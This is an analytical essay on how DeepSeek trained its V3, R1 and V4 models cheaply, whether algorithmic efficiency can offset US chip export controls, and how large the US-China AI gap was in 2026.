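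A router tends to pick the same few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router picks. After every training step, the software lowered the bonus of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones.

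### Compressing the attention memory

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens when choosing the next one. It stores a set of numbers for each earlier token to avoid recalculating them, so the amount of stored data grows with the length of the conversation. In each layer, V3 stores one short, compressed list of numbers per token and reconstructs the numbers attention needs from it.

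Zhao and colleagues put V3's store at 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in July 2024. Of an H800's 80 gigabytes of memory, a conversation of 100,000 tokens would take up 7 with V3 and 52 with Llama. The smaller store mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run, so it explains little of the $5.576 million.

### Calculating with 8-bit numbers

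The H800 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and 8-bit numbers need half the memory and half the bandwidth between chips. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values. If one number in a large group is far bigger than the rest, a scale wide enough to include it rounds the others to nearly zero. DeepSeek used a separate scale for every 128 numbers passing through the model and for every 128-by-128 block of parameters, so an outlier reduces precision only within its own group.

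Another problem was that the chip kept only about 14 bits of precision when it added up long lists of products. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2 per cent. To reduce it, the engineers had the chip move its running total to a more precise 32-bit register after every 128 terms. They also kept the parts of the model most sensitive to low precision, including attention and the router, at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error with 16-bit training.

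DeepSeek was the first to show that training with 8-bit numbers works on a very large open model. Patel and colleagues wrote that the leading American laboratories had been training this way for some time.

### Working around the slow links

A mixture-of-experts model sends a lot of data between chips, because the experts that process a token are rarely all on the same chip. DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Without optimization, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating.

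DeepSeek first reduced network traffic by sending each token to at most four of the eight servers. A token crosses the slow network between servers, which runs at 50 gigabytes per second, only once for each server it is sent to. Links inside that server, which reach about 160 gigabytes per second in practice, then carry it to the right chips.

DeepSeek then hid most of the remaining communication delay with a scheduling method called DualPipe. Training alternates between a forward pass, which makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one batch of text with the backward pass of another, so a chip can calculate for one batch while data for the other is in transit.

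These workarounds had drawbacks. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic. It also gave up tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting a single calculation across several chips, because that method depends on fast links. Even so, gaps in the schedule took up about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step.

### The arithmetic of the training run

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from text, took about:

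6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. That makes 2.788 million hours, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rent of $2 each:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

Outsiders can check whether 2,048 chips could have done the work. The 2.664 million hours of pre-training are 9.59 billion seconds:

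3.29 × 10^24 ÷ 9.59 × 10^9 ≈ 343 trillion operations per second per chip

An H800 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so V3's training ran at roughly 35 per cent of that peak. Zhao and colleagues reported a slightly higher rate of 385 trillion, or 39 per cent, because they included the work done by attention, which the rule of six leaves out. They measured 272.8 billion tokens a day, and at that speed 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days. Dividing 2.664 million chip-hours among 2,048 chips also gives 54 days, so the figures are consistent and DeepSeek would not have needed undisclosed chips for this run.

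Few Western developers publish such numbers, but Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP, by the rule of six) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours | 2.66 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) |
| Operations per second per chip | 343 trillion | 341 trillion |

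Meta used almost 12 times as many chip-hours to train Llama as DeepSeek used for V3, and nearly all of the difference comes from the number of parameters used for each token. The two companies got nearly the same speed from each chip. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic and scheduling seem to have made its restricted chip about as fast as an H100 running ordinary 16-bit training, while the mixture of experts reduced the amount of computation. Comparing V3 with Llama makes V3 look especially efficient, though, because Meta chose a dense design when other Western developers, such as France's Mistral, were already using mixtures of experts.

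### What the $5.576 million leaves out

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) noted that the low figure challenged assumptions about what advanced AI requires. DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model to see what difference it makes.) The figure also excludes salaries and any failed attempts. The rent it includes is notional because, as DatacenterDynamics pointed out, DeepSeek did not rent the servers.

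Patel and colleagues compared citing the figure to giving the price of one part as the price of the whole product. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, and estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus another $944 million to operate.

Their estimate depends on how many chips DeepSeek has, which is disputed. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC in January 2025 that it had about 50,000 H100s. Patel and colleagues agreed on the total, but believed it included only about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, shared between DeepSeek and High-Flyer. That leaves about 30,000 weaker chips, such as the H20. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought it very likely that some of DeepSeek's chips had been smuggled. According to Maginative, he was working from the reported total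 of 50,000, so his account isn't independent support for it. Nvidia said in June 2025 that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s.

A large stock of chips would be consistent with the low cost of training V3. On 50,000 chips, the 2.788 million chip-hours of training would have taken about 56 hours. DeepSeek would also have needed chips for experiments and for serving its users, and Patel and colleagues reported that developing the compressed attention alone took several months.

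### Whether V3 was unusually cheap

Amodei argued that V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. DatacenterDynamics quotes his reasoning, which goes like this:

1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, nine to twelve months before V3.
2. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much.
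3. V3 was worse than Sonnet, by an amount worth roughly another factor of two in cost.
4. A cost about eight times lower would therefore have been normal.

Suppose that Sonnet cost $30 million. Amodei's eightfold reduction gives $3.75 million, so at $5.6 million V3 was actually a bit dearer than the trend. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, the third step drops out and the expected cost is $7.5 million to $10 million, which makes V3 somewhat cheaper than the trend. The conclusion therefore turns on how good V3 was. DeepSeek's own tests gave a mixed answer (R1 and OpenAI's o1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering):

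| Test (% correct) | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5 | 88.3 | 87.2 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 59.1 | 65.0 | 49.9 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 42.0 | 50.8 | 38.8 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 16.0 | 9.3 | 79.8 | 79.2 |

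V3 was far ahead of Sonnet in mathematics and clearly behind it in science and software. Amodei also had an interest in the matter, because he runs a competitor and was calling for tighter export controls. But even under the assumptions more favorable to DeepSeek, V3 beat the trend by less than a factor of two, much less than the comparison with Llama suggests. Some of that saving may also have come from training on the outputs of American models, as OpenAI has alleged.

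### Whether scarcity forced the savings

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers with too few chips learn to use them more efficiently.

Part of V3's design fits this account. DeepSeek's engineers say they avoided tensor parallelism because of the H800's slower links, and sent each token to at most four servers to suit the chip's network. But those measures only recovered speed that the H800 had lost. The mixture-of-experts design saves just as much computation on an unrestricted chip, and DeepSeek, a start-up funded by its parent company, had good reason to economise anyway.

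Even if the chip shortage inspired clever engineering, it benefited DeepSeek only if the company was better off with 2,048 chips than it would have been with the 16,384 that its network could support. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, evidently did not think so. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek also published its methods, and Amodei expected American companies to use them in training runs costing billions of dollars. In that case, the savings would help most where chips are plentiful.

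### R1 and the cost of reasoning

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, having trained it from V3 with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes several answers to a problem, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score above the group's average. In DeepSeek's tests, this training doubled V3's score in competition mathematics and brought R1 roughly level with OpenAI's o1, announced the previous September.

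The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) did not mention compute. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left it out to hide how many chips it had. A revised version in September 2025 gave the figures. DeepSeek had used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train an experimental model, R1-Zero, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. With 5,000 chip-hours for preparing data, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rent of $2 per chip-hour.

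Training R1 took only 5 per cent of what V3 took, which doesn't support the suspicion of Patel and colleagues, at least for the final runs. The R1 total leaves out DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which it ran on A100s. News reports that R1 cost $294,000 also left out the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on. The two together come to $5.87 million.

Reinforcement learning also changes which hardware matters. The model has to generate enormous numbers of practice answers, so much of the training is inference. Compressed attention, which did little to reduce the cost of training V3, therefore became useful for training R1. This workload also suits chips like the H20, which have fast memory but limited computing power.

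### V4 and the shortage of chips

DeepSeek released a preview of its next main model, V4, in April 2026, in two sizes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the parameters and tokens, from which the rule of six gives a rough estimate of pre-training compute:

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
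| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

V4-Pro needed about three times as much compute as V3. At V3's speed, its pre-training would have taken 160 days on the same 2,048 H800s and cost about $16 million in rent. V4-Flash demonstrates efficiency better. It took a quarter less compute than V3, yet even before post-training it beat V3.2, a later version of V3, on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks.

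V4 compresses the attention memory further. Some layers merge neighbouring entries and look up only the relevant ones, while others merge many more entries and look at all of them. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much calculation per new token as V3.2 and 10 per cent as much memory. DeepSeek also refined its method of overlapping communication with calculation. In tests on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast with the method as in strong versions without it.

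But DeepSeek still did not have enough chips. At the launch, Baptista reported for Reuters, DeepSeek said V4-Pro could cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity". It said the price could fall sharply once large systems built on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips arrived later in the year. Instead, DeepSeek more than quadrupled V4-Pro's peak price in August. The obstacle was not a lack of money, since Fortune (2026) wrote in April that DeepSeek wasn't short of cash and was seeking investment mainly to keep its researchers. By DeepSeek's own estimate, V4-Pro trailed the best American models in reasoning by three to six months.

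### The difficulty of training on Huawei chips

DeepSeek has not said exactly which chips it used to train V4. Huawei said its processors were used for part of V4-Flash's training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, but DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. The South China Morning Post reported at the time that the most advanced Chinese models still relied on American chips for training.

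The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's but never completed a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its office to help. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascends for inference, and the release was delayed. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in June 2026.

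The leap in that headline was a Huawei-led project to post-train V4-Pro. The Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had adjusted all of the model's parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This is a real advance, since the chips had to both run and correct a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. But post-training usually takes less computing than pre-training. It took 0.2 per cent of V3's chip-hours, and even R1's reinforcement learning added only 5 per cent.

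DeepSeek now plans to train models on Huawei chips too. Liang told investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. On 30 September DeepSeek released versions of its core software for Huawei's Ascend chips. In November the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek would train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, named the Ascend 950 as the main training chip.

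In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027. They think Huawei needs a leading developer to prove that its chips work, and DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". They also found signs of manufacturing trouble. Only some of the Ascend 950's processors and memory stacks meet the intended specification, so Huawei sells the chip in several grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. DeepSeek can adapt its software to those chips, but how much it can train will depend on how many high-grade ones Huawei can make.

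## Whether better algorithms can replace missing chips

DeepSeek trained V3 in about a twelfth of the chip-hours that Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B, and many people concluded that clever software would defeat the chip controls. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Every year, researchers find ways to train an equally good model with less compute.
2. These savings are as large for a company with few chips as for a company with many.
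3. A company under export controls can learn the new methods or discover them itself.
4. Better methods also make up for missing chips when the company runs its models for customers.
5. A shortage of chips therefore delays the company but does not keep it behind.

Companies with plenty of chips can use the better methods too, so the conclusion doesn't follow even if every other step is true. The other steps still matter, because a company that gets smaller savings than its rivals, or learns of new methods late, will take much longer to catch up.

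### How fast training methods improve

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a training method yields per unit of compute. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they take the improvement in models over some period, subtract the part that extra compute would explain, and credit the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity growth. The resulting estimate also includes the effect of anything else that improved, such as the training data.

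*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the longest record, covering hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months. That is a factor of 2.83 a year, usually rounded to 3, and 22,000 over the whole period.

A newer estimate is about twice as fast. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F:

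C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta had trained each generation with a single set of methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same capability fell each year by a factor of:

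e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This figure is very uncertain because a small change in k changes it a lot. The yearly gain is a factor of 4 with the value of k from Llama 2 alone, and 20 with the value from Llama 3.1. Once Ho and colleagues allowed for statistical error, their range was 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites other estimates between 3 and 60.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan argued that algorithms had come to dominate the growth in capability, so total training compute was now a poor guide to what a model could do. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, gives the supporting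 figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on a broad index of capability rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored worse, at 137 against 149.

The loss figures don't include the gains from later reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the improvement isn't due to better methods alone.

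Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). On the online forum LessWrong, backslashN pointed out that this figure includes reinforcement learning (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user replied that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

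A run of 10^26 FLOP is within reach of a big Chinese company. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, it would take:

10^26 ÷ (343 × 10^12) ≈ 2.9 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 81 million chip-hours

Several Chinese internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H800, so each company could finish such a run in about 11 months. Pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about a tenth as much compute. So the size of a single training run no longer prevents a well-supplied Chinese company from matching many of the 2026 Claude models. The company would also need Anthropic's methods, or enough compute for the experiments to find its own.

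### Whether the savings depend on scale

Some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts is only 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. If most algorithmic progress comes from such methods, a company with few chips benefits less from it.

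In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate results gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with published estimates for methods they had not tested, the total was below 100.

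Scale seems to explain most of the shortfall. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they set a more demanding target. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training budget in 2023. At that scale, the switch to transformers was worth a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data, called Chinchilla scaling, was worth 3.7, and the remaining improvements 2.6:

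352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The paper's own total, calculated from unrounded figures, is a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1-fold a year. For a tiny model trained with 10^16 FLOP, the estimated gain over the whole period is perhaps 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware. These numbers are rough because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters and the analysis stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

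| Estimate | Period | Yearly gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | 2.8× | Treats the gain as the same at every scale |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | Extrapolates from very small models |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models up to 2025 | 6× (range 1–50×) | Takes k from only 12 Llama models |

A university laboratory has too little compute to benefit much from algorithms whose gains depend on scale, but the leading Chinese developers have enough. DeepSeek used 250 times as much compute for V3 as the 2023 budget in the extrapolation, so it already gets the large gains from transformers.

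A Chinese developer whose chip supply stopped growing would miss some of the measured yearly progress, because part of it came from applying existing methods at ever larger scale. Suppose a company had adopted transformers in 2017 and kept its training budget at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP until 2023. From the figures above, better methods would have given it at most about a tenfold gain (3.7 × 2.6) over those six years, or roughly 1.5-fold a year. Better data would have added to that, but the company would still have fallen well short of a sixfold yearly gain.

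There are two reasons not to treat 1.5 as a ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts the finding about scale but suggests that growing compute may have led researchers to discover methods suited to large scale. Researchers short of chips would look for different methods, and DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which beat V3.2 on most tests with less pre-training compute than V3, suggests that they can find some. Davidson adds that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so growth in scale would barely inflate their measurements.

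### Effective compute and the time needed to catch up

To compare companies that differ in both chips and methods, researchers combine the two:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × physical compute

A company with 10,000 chips and methods three times as efficient as usual has as much effective compute as one with 30,000 of the same chips and ordinary methods.

Now suppose that a Chinese company has a share s of the leader's effective compute, and that its own effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. If both companies use equally good methods today, s is simply its share of the leader's physical compute. The Chinese company reaches the leader's present level after t years, when:

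s × g^t = 1

Solving for t gives:

t = ln(1/s) ÷ ln g

If a company has a tenth of the leader's compute, ln(1/s) is 2.303. The company needs 2.303 ÷ 1.099 = 2.1 years if g is 3, and 2.303 ÷ 1.792 = 1.3 years if g is 6.

| Share of the leader's compute | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.7 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 1/5 | 4.0 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 1/10 | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
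| 1/100 | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the shortage, so even a drastic shortage causes a fairly modest delay. Cutting a company from a tenth of the leader's compute to a hundredth only doubles the delay. The growth rate, g, matters as much as the shortage, and it includes new chips as well as better methods. If a company's methods improve threefold a year while its stock of chips doubles, its g is 6. Controls that stop a company from adding chips therefore slow it down even if it keeps all the chips it has.

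But the leader does not stand still for those 2.1 years. Say it starts with 100 units of effective compute and the Chinese company with 10, and both improve threefold a year. After one year they have 300 and 30, and after two years 900 and 90. When the Chinese company reaches 100, the leader is at 1,000, still ten times ahead. In general, the Chinese company's share after t years is:

s × (g of the Chinese company ÷ g of the leader)^t

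The share rises only if the Chinese company grows faster than the leader. If the leader also triples its chips every year, its effective compute grows ninefold a year. After two years, the leader has 8,100 units and the Chinese company has 90, so the gap has widened from tenfold to ninetyfold.

The leader's growth rate also determines how many months behind the Chinese company appears to be, so a short lag can still mean a large difference in resources. The leader was at the Chinese company's present level ln(1/s) ÷ ln g years ago, where g is now the leader's own annual growth factor. At threefold growth, a tenfold gap is 2.1 years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, and a tenfold gap is only 11 months.

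### Denying a capability and keeping a lead

Whether software efficiency defeats the controls depends on what the US government wants them to achieve. It may want to stop China from building models with a particular ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, or to keep American models ahead of Chinese ones.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more companies can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys a better model every year, which helps the biggest spenders as well.

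They illustrate this with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual who all get the same efficiency improvements. The large investor reaches a new ability first. The medium-sized company reaches it later and the individual later still, but by then the large investor has moved on to better models.

Because of the access effect, export controls cannot permanently deny China a fixed ability. If an ability takes ten times the compute that a Chinese company has, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the company can reach it in about two years. Controls can still delay access, which is useful if somebody takes advantage of the extra time. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model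 might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one had helped to design.

The performance effect lets the leader stay ahead, but the lead may not be worth much. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a tenfold lead in compute is now nearly worthless for that task. If a Chinese model is already good enough for most office work, many customers will not pay for a better American one. But even a small lead can be valuable in direct competition, where a trading firm with a slightly faster model may take most of the profit. An American lead is therefore likely to last longer in cyberattack and defence than in answering routine questions.

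### Whether new methods reach companies with fewer chips

The calculations so far assume that both sides get the same methods at the same time. This is roughly true for published research, and the EAR don't cover most published technology. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 17 innovations behind DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, only five of which DeepSeek developed itself.

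American companies now publish much less about their methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods still spread when they leak, when researchers change employers, and when other companies work them out independently. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still publish in detail, so American companies probably learn more from Chinese research papers than Chinese companies learn from American ones.

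McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. If secret methods make the leader's training three times as efficient, a company with a tenth of the leader's chips has a thirtieth of its effective compute. If that company's effective compute triples every year, it will take 3.1 years to reach the leader's current level, compared with 2.1 years if it had the same methods.

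AI companies can't always keep their methods secret for long. OpenAI announced o1 without explaining how it was trained, and DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched it four months later. Knowing that a method exists helps competitors find it, though DeepSeek may also have benefited from training on the outputs of American models.

Companies can also build on a model whose weights the developer has published, such as Meta's Llama 2, without repeating the original training run. This lets them benefit from the developer's compute, but the model they start with is only as capable as the developer chooses to release.

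### Whether finding new methods takes many chips

A company that can't learn a method from others has to discover it, and researchers test ideas by training models. In a 2025 paper, Barnett studied how much compute this takes, looking at 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, Barnett worked out the total computation in the original experiments and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

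| Innovation | What it does | Compute used (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10^19 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Calculates attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides a model's training data structures among many chips | Negligible, but needs many chips |

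About half of the innovations would have been possible on hardware no faster than eight H100s, and about half with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter needed almost no calculation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though researchers still needed a lot of hardware to test some of them. Barnett concluded that export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

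That conclusion is probably too strong. The figures cover only the experiments in the published papers, not earlier failures or later checks that a method still helps in a large model. This matters because some of the most valuable methods look unimpressive in small tests. The transformer's inventors trained their models on a machine with eight chips, but nobody could have learned from one small run how much the transformer's advantage would grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could prevent researchers from discovering such methods.

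The experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues until 2028, a typical innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. DeepSeek could manage this, but 10^24 FLOP is 40 per cent of what it used to pre-train V4-Flash, so it could not run many experiments of that size if it expected most of them to fail.

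Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that allows a rough estimate of the handicap. In this model, which comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the rate of progress in software is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose a Chinese company has as many researchers as the leader, and equally good ones, but a tenth of the compute for experiments. It makes progress at 0.1^0.45, or 0.355, of the leader's rate. If the leader's methods improve sixfold a year, the Chinese company's improve 1.9-fold (6^0.355). With no new chips and no help from published research, it would need 3.6 years to reach the leader's present level, compared with 1.3 years at the leader's pace. The exponents are assumptions, but the result shows how much a shortage could slow a company that had to discover everything for itself.

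AI systems that write code and suggest experiments could replace some of the labour in AI research, but not the compute. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall AI progress by only 15 to 20 per cent, partly because researchers still need compute to run experiments. The evaluation group METR had attributed 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after allowing for the extra research compute that Anthropic would have had reason to add. Kaplan, despite stressing algorithms, called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

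### Serving users and running agents

Barnett's *The Closing Window* notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. A company that can train a model can therefore easily run a copy of it, but running enough copies for millions of customers is much harder. A fleet of 10,000 chips working all year provides 87.6 million chip-hours, 31 times as many as V3's entire training took. Zhipu uses 100,000 Chinese chips to serve just one of its models.

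Efficiency helps here too. The price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any other transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. But lower prices also increase use. Despite their unusually efficient models, DeepSeek and Zhipu raised prices in 2026 because they did not have enough chips to meet demand.

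Some advances in training even increase the number of chips needed to run a model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. But these models reason at greater length, so each answer takes much more computing power. A company short of chips might train a stronger model this way and be unable to offer it widely.

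The shortage matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. If two companies have equally good and efficient models, the one with a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many agents at once. Better algorithms let both companies run more agents, but the ratio stays the same. Having fewer chips mainly limits sales for a chatbot business, but a company that uses agents for its own research will also improve its methods more slowly. If the leader's effective compute grew sixfold a year and the Chinese company's grew threefold, the Chinese company's compute would halve relative to the leader's every year.

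### The gap between American and Chinese AI in 2026

By percentage scores, Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent.

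Such percentages are hard to interpret, because the same difference in ability can produce a large or small difference in scores. In the model that Ho and colleagues used to build their scale, a score depends on a model's capability C, the test's difficulty D, and a number α that sets how sharply scores rise:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

They found that leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. If an American model is exactly one year ahead of a Chinese one, and α is 3 for illustration, the American model scores 84 per cent on a test where the Chinese model scores 50. On an easier test where the Chinese model scores 95 per cent, the American one scores 99. The same two models are therefore 34 points apart on the first test and 4 points apart on the second.

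The gap between models is easier to compare when measured in months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October 2026 scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. This compares open models with closed ones rather than China with America, but the best open-weight models are Chinese. In April, DeepSeek estimated that its V4-Pro trailed the best American models in reasoning by three to six months.

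Both estimates leave out unreleased models. In November, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, while its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. 机器之心 also gives a score of 169.9 for Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. Anthropic's public models had therefore gained 9.5 points in about five months, and at that pace the internal model was three to four months ahead of Fable 5.2. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so one can't simply add those months to the gap.

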